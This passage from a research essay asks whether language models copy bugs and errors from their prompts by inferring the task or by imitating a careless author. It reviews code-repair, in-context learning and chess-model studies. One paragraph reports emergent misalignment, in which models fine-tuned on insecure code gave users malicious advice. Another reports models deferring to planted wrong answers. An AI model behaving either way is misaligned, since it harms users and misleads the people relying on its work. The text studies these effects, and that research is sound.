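### Models that reason first or may edit the code

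Reasoning before answering did not remove the problem when Guo and colleagues tested models on lines of code with a history of bugs. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, wrote the exact fix in 76 of the 546 cases (13.92%) and the exact bug in 65. On ordinary lines, it wrote the exact correct line 29.85% of the time.

Later studies let models change the existing code, which removes the need for tricks like `return -s`. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) examines reused code that has a flaw in its new context. The researchers asked models to explain their reasoning as they adapted the code, then analysed 50 outputs by hand. In nearly 60% of them, the models overlooked the flaw and reproduced it as correct code. Kimi-K2, for instance, omitted a semicolon from a returned value although neighbouring functions showed the right format. Qwen3 kept a check for a standard deviation of zero without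 considering that the function supplying the value could return nothing. The sample is small, but CodeGen's most common failure in 2023 was also to continue as if the flaw weren't there.

Telling the model that the code is wrong should help with noticing. Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, did this with three OpenAI models from 2025, gpt-5-nano, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.1, all set to reason before answering. Seven contest programmers supplied their submissions to the site Codeforces, from which the researchers built 567 pairs of a failed program and the same person's later fix. They measured how alike two programs are by

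similarity = lines kept / (lines kept + lines deleted + lines added)

and used only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.6. Changing one line of a 20-line program keeps 19 lines, deletes one and adds one, which gives 19/21, or about 0.9.

In one condition, the prompt included the failed program, the reason for its rejection, and instructions to fix the bug while changing as few lines as possible. In another, the prompt included only the problem, and the model wrote its own solution. The models solved more problems by writing from scratch than by fixing the failed program, even when that program was already close to the human fix. When asked for a fix, they tended to change more lines than the human had, and sometimes replaced the whole program.

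The models still did worse with a flawed draft than with no draft, as CodeGen had. This time they were told that there was a bug, so the difficulty was in finding and fixing it within someone else's design. However, two features of the experiment favour starting from scratch. The instruction to fix the program included a warning that every changed line would lower the score, which may have discouraged necessary changes. Stoica and colleagues also acknowledge that Codeforces problems are common in training data, so the models may have remembered some solutions.

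Stoica and colleagues ran the tests only after a model had given its final answer. An assistant that runs its own code could learn from a single test on [2, 3] that `return s` is wrong, even if it had missed the `-=`. It would still have to decide whether to fix the draft or replace it, and a replacement that passes the tests may discard parts of the design that the programmer wanted to keep.

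## Does the model infer the task or imitate its author's competence?

Both hypotheses can follow from a single theory. Most documents have one author, who writes about one subject with a certain amount of care. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer from the earlier words what kind of document it is continuing. It could infer the author's task, skill, or both.

### Inferring what lies behind a document

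Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) put this idea into mathematical form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that every training document has a hidden "concept", written θ, that determines which words tend to follow which. In short biographies, for example, a name leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. If a prompt lists people with their nationalities, the same concept lies behind every example, and a model that has learned to infer concepts from documents can infer this one too. Its answer is an average over all the concepts that could have produced the prompt:

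P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | θ, prompt) · P(θ | prompt)

With each example, the concepts that predict it badly lose weight, until one concept dominates the sum.

Prompts made of examples differ from ordinary documents. A biography, for instance, would not jump from "German" to the next person's name. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's answers still approach the best possible ones as examples are added, provided that each example gives more information about the concept than these jumps hide.

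They also trained small transformers on artificial documents built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with model size, from 60% with 4 layers to 85% with 16. The models failed when the prompts used concepts missing from the training documents. This limit may not apply to all transformers, since *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work in which transformers handled types of functions that were absent from their training.

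A concept in this theory can be any property that runs through a whole document, such as the task of naming nationalities or a habit of getting them wrong. The theory alone therefore doesn't favour task inference over competence imitation.

### From documents to authors

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Andreas claims that a language model sometimes forms a rough, partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote its prompt, and that this representation influences what the model writes next.

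Andreas illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and a third believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and no byline. He trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. After five statements, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal numbers with 98% accuracy. When he set those numbers to their average for the first type of author, the network wrote that type's statements 89% of the time.

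As evidence from real text, Andreas cites a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to testing competence than work on opinions and beliefs does. It uses the idea of a persona, a group of authors whose writing shares features. The researchers trained small transformers on equations from several labelled authors, each of whom used either the true or a false meaning of each arithmetic operator. When some authors were reliable on nearly all operators and others on almost none, the models extended an author's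 reliability to an operator they had never seen that author use. When each author was reliable on different operators, the researchers found no clear pattern.

If language models imitate the competence of a prompt's apparent author, bad examples in one area should lower the quality of their work in another only if the same people tend to be bad at both in the training text. A programmer who gets one function wrong will plausibly get others wrong, but it is less obvious that someone who mislabels film reviews also writes poor Python.

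The same experiment also showed that a network can imitate an unreliable author and still represent the right answer. Joshi and colleagues could read both the true and the false result from the network's internal activations, whichever author the equation came from. The network seemed to compute both and then output the one that fit the author.

### The arithmetic of a careless author

A small calculation shows what a predictor of this kind would do with buggy code. Let 20% of programmers be careless, with bugs in 60% of their functions, and let the rest be careful, with bugs in 10%. If the prompt holds b buggy functions and c correct ones, Bayes' rule gives the probability w that their author is careless:

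w = 0.2 · 0.6^b · 0.4^c / (0.2 · 0.6^b · 0.4^c + 0.8 · 0.1^b · 0.9^c)

chance of a bug in the next function = 0.6 · w + 0.1 · (1 − w)

| Functions in the prompt | Author is careless | Next function has a bug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One buggy | 60% | 40% |
| One buggy, one correct | 40% | 30% |
| Two buggy | 90% | 55% |
| Three buggy | 98% | 59% |
| Three correct | 2% | 11% |

The numbers are invented for illustration, not fitted to Codex or any other model, but the calculation resembles the Codex results in several ways. One bad example raises the rate a lot, and the third adds little because the rate can never exceed the careless author's 60%.

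A comment asking for correct code has little effect. After three bugs, the odds are 54 to 1 that the author is careless. Even if careful authors were ten times as likely as careless ones to write such a comment, the odds would only fall to 5.4 to 1, and the chance of another bug would drop from 59% to 52%.

The calculation also assumes that the predictor can recognise a bug. Without that ability, it would stay at 20% whatever the prompt contained, and there would be no 48-point gap between three buggy examples and three correct ones. If models get better at recognising bugs as they get larger, the gap would therefore widen.

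### The objection that models are not Bayesian

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that any Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data carries no information, as with coin tosses. Its forecast for the next item must equal its average forecast for later items, even if it first generates the items in between, because the items it generates give it no new information.

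The calculation above passes this test. After one buggy function, the forecast is 40%. If the predictor writes the next function itself, that function has a bug 40% of the time, which raises the forecast after it to 55%. The other 60% of the time the function is correct, which lowers the forecast to 30%. The average forecast is 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 30% = 40%.

Falck and colleagues tested whether in-context learning is Bayesian in models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, all now outdated. Given 50 simulated coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more frequent when they generated 100. Given numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main comparison clearly failed except GPT-3.5, which deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records that paired a symptom with a disease. Falck and colleagues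 conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

The result rules out an exact Bayesian account but is weaker evidence against an approximate one. As Falck and colleagues explain, a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long sequence. A 1% chance per item grows to 22% over 25 items and 63% over 100. They kept their sequences short for this reason and used only simple synthetic data.

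Order also matters in most real text. A programmer may get tired, or may fix an early habit later in the file, so recent examples can be the better guide to what comes next. The models Kossen and colleagues tested leaned towards whichever labelling rule they had seen last. This breaks the Bayesian rule for coin tosses, where order doesn't matter, but it may be sensible for documents. *AutoElicit* (2024), a study of language models in predictive modelling, treats whether a model follows Bayesian inference as a question to test separately for each task. Author inference remains a reasonable rough description, but we shouldn't expect a real model's bug rate to follow the table.

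### Why a swap looks like a task and scattered bugs look like poor skill

In the calculation, only the author's skill was unknown. When the task is also unknown, the pattern of errors determines whether a reader should reconsider the author's skill or the task.

In the earlier calculation, the evidence already pointed towards a reversed scheme by the third contrary label. After 32, the reversed scheme would be over 4,000 times as probable as coin tossing, even if only one labeller in a million used it and the rest tossed coins.

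If 8 of the 32 labels are wrong, in no particular pattern, a reversed scheme can't account for the 24 correct ones. A labeller who errs a quarter of the time is about 1,300 times more likely to produce this sequence than one who errs one time in twenty. The errors are therefore evidence of how careful the labeller is, but the task is still ordinary sentiment classification. A helpful model would ignore the errors instead of making its own at the same rate.

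Results on at least one kind of task favour task inference. *MIR-Bench* (2025) asked 15 models to infer patterns from 64 to 1,024 input-output examples, of which between 1 in 64 and 3 in 4 were wrong. Only some prompts warned the models about the errors. It describes the models as "quite robust" to the wrong examples, as task inference predicts for scattered errors.

It is harder to infer a task from buggy code than from wrong labels, because a function can go wrong in so many ways. The bugs in the Codex prompts share poor quality but no rule that a model could apply to a new problem.

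But if every function in a file left out the last item of its list, the omission would look like a convention for marking ranges. The off-by-one sums that Gemma-2 continued were errors of this kind. A model could therefore use the same mechanism to treat a consistent swap as a task and a set of unrelated bugs as a sign of poor skill.

### Four explanations compared

The experiments also did not rule out two other explanations, local copying and confusion at an unusual prompt. The table shows what each of the four explanations predicts.

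| | Reversed task | Weak author | Local copying | Odd input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of new error | Follows the rule in the examples | Varies, as a careless person's errors do | Repeats a word or pattern from the prompt | Erratic, or the same answer every time |
| Effect of a plain instruction | Repairs most of the damage | Small, unless it is strong evidence of a better author | Small, because the pattern is still there | Some help if it makes the prompt more familiar |
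| Effect of model size | Larger models follow the rule more fully | Larger models notice poor work more often | Unclear | Larger models cope better |
| Spread to other tasks | None | Yes, to other work by the same kind of author | Only where the same pattern fits | Any strange prompt does harm, even a correct one |

The best way to tell the explanations apart is to look at what kind of errors the model makes. After flipped labels, text-davinci-002 reversed about 84% of its answers, as a model that had inferred a reversed task would. Evidence is thinner for the varied, careless errors we would expect from a model imitating a weak author. Models from 2022 mostly reasoned soundly after examples of invalid reasoning. When Dinh and colleagues took the endings CodeGen wrote for artificially flawed drafts and attached them to correct drafts, those endings passed about three quarters as often as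 its normal ones. Two findings support local copying. Attention heads in GPT-J fetched false labels, and coding agents left out the same check as a neighbouring function. GPT-J's scores after wrongly labelled film reviews match those of a model that gives one answer every time, which fits the explanation that the model is reacting to odd input. Chen and colleagues reported how often Codex's functions failed but not how, so we can't use the kind of error to tell whether Codex was imitating a weak author or reacting to odd input.

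More recent models still copy heavily. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (*Pigeonholing*, 2026) put a wrong answer into the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, and then asked for a solution to the same problem. Across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. In smaller models, it fell further as the same mistake appeared more times. The models also tended to repeat a *correct* sample solution when other approaches would have worked, which inference about a weak author cannot explain. Because the planted answer was for the same problem the model had to solve, these results are evidence of copying or deference to the user, not of poor quality spreading from one problem to another.

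If models were inferring the task from their examples, instructions should have helped more than they did. Telling Llama 2 about a label flip stopped helping once the prompt held many examples, and Codex wrote worse code even though each docstring stated the task. The comment in the Codex experiment had little effect, which is consistent with the model imitating a less competent author. But a warning brought Claude Opus 5 back to its normal level alongside insecure services, probably because instruction tuning makes a model treat a warning as an order and not only as a clue about the author. Instructions do not always stop copying, since Copilot and Cursor kept reproducing defects from code that the researchers had told them to ignore. Fuller task descriptions made GPT-J less sensitive to wrong labels, perhaps because they clarified the task or because they made the prompt less strange.

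The effect of model size is mixed. Larger base models followed flipped labels more closely, as they would if they inferred a reversed task, but Flan-PaLM kept to the ordinary labels at every size. The gap between Codex's results with correct and buggy examples grew with size, which fits imitation of a weak author. However, a gap in points can grow for other reasons, and larger CodeGen models kept a greater share of their correct solutions after flawed drafts. Halawi and colleagues removed the copying heads only from GPT-J, so their test can't show a trend with size. Large Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models barely reacted to unusual but correct examples, as the odd-input explanation predicts.

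If a model imitates a weak author, its work on unrelated tasks should also get worse, and this prediction most clearly separates author imitation from the other explanations. The Codex models did write worse functions after seeing buggy solutions to unrelated problems, although every problem was a short Python exercise. The behavior of coding agents mostly fits local copying instead, because they picked up particular flaws that suited the new code rather than becoming generally careless. The flipped-label experiments don't test whether a reversed labeling scheme affects a different task. Unusual input can also lower accuracy without any errors in the examples, as Qiu and colleagues' edited reviews did even though every label was correct.

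### Telling or showing a model how good the author is

More direct tests change what the prompt implies about its author and then measure performance on material the prompt doesn't cover. Andreas describes one that used TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. A model answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Neither of the last two prompts contained facts relevant to the test questions.

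False answers on some topics therefore led to false answers on others, as the weak-author explanation predicts. The helpful prompt both described the author and showed sample answers, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered. The experiment also tested misconceptions, which a writer may sincerely believe, rather than mistakes of skill such as bugs. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* found that naming a respected programmer as a file's author made little difference to the security of Copilot's code.

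Joshi and colleagues used the same questions with Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model from 2023. Twenty truthful examples in the prompt raised its truthfulness on other questions substantially, while ten did not. They also fine-tuned the model:

| Fine-tuning data | Truthful answers on new questions |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Truthful answers | 74% |
| Untruthful answers | 10% |
| Ordinary trivia questions | 24% |

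The trivia result suggests that practice at answering questions does not explain the gain. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the model could be using a simpler clue, since many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on untruthful answers lowered it to 31%.

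Fine-tuning on insecure code can also cause misbehaviour unrelated to code. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained this way misbehaved broadly, for example by giving users malicious advice. The broad misbehaviour did not appear when the training data gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security. If the models were only learning to reproduce insecure code, the reason should not have mattered, so this is good evidence that the implied character or motive of the author matters.

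The effects of narrow fine-tuning spread unevenly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict which test questions would be affected by looking at the model's internal activity on them before fine-tuning. What a model has already learned therefore seems to influence where the new behaviour appears. These experiments changed the weights, though, so they don't show that a few bad examples in a prompt affect behaviour as widely.

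Chess allows a cleaner test of skill because players have ratings. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes a model that receives both players' ratings before the first move, so that it can play at a chosen strength. A rating of 1,500 is encoded as 60% of a learned "weak" signal and 40% of a "strong" one.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained models to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million chess games between people, without giving them the players' ratings. A simple classifier applied to the larger model's internal activity could still distinguish players rated below 1,550 from those rated above 2,050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. The model had learned to estimate skill because skill helps to predict moves.

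This model won 69.6% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess engine, but only 16.7% when each game began with 20 random moves. Karvonen suggests that the model inferred from the random moves that the players were weak and continued as weak players would. To test whether it could do better, he subtracted its average internal activity in games by weak players from its average in games by strong ones, and added a vector derived this way to its activity during play. This raised its win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% after random moves, but only from 69.6% to 72.3% after a normal opening.

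The model could therefore play better moves than it had been playing, and the skill vector led it to play some of them, as competence imitation predicts. But the vector recovered only about half of the lost wins. Part of the remaining loss may come from the model's inexperience with the positions that random moves produce, which rarely occur in human games.
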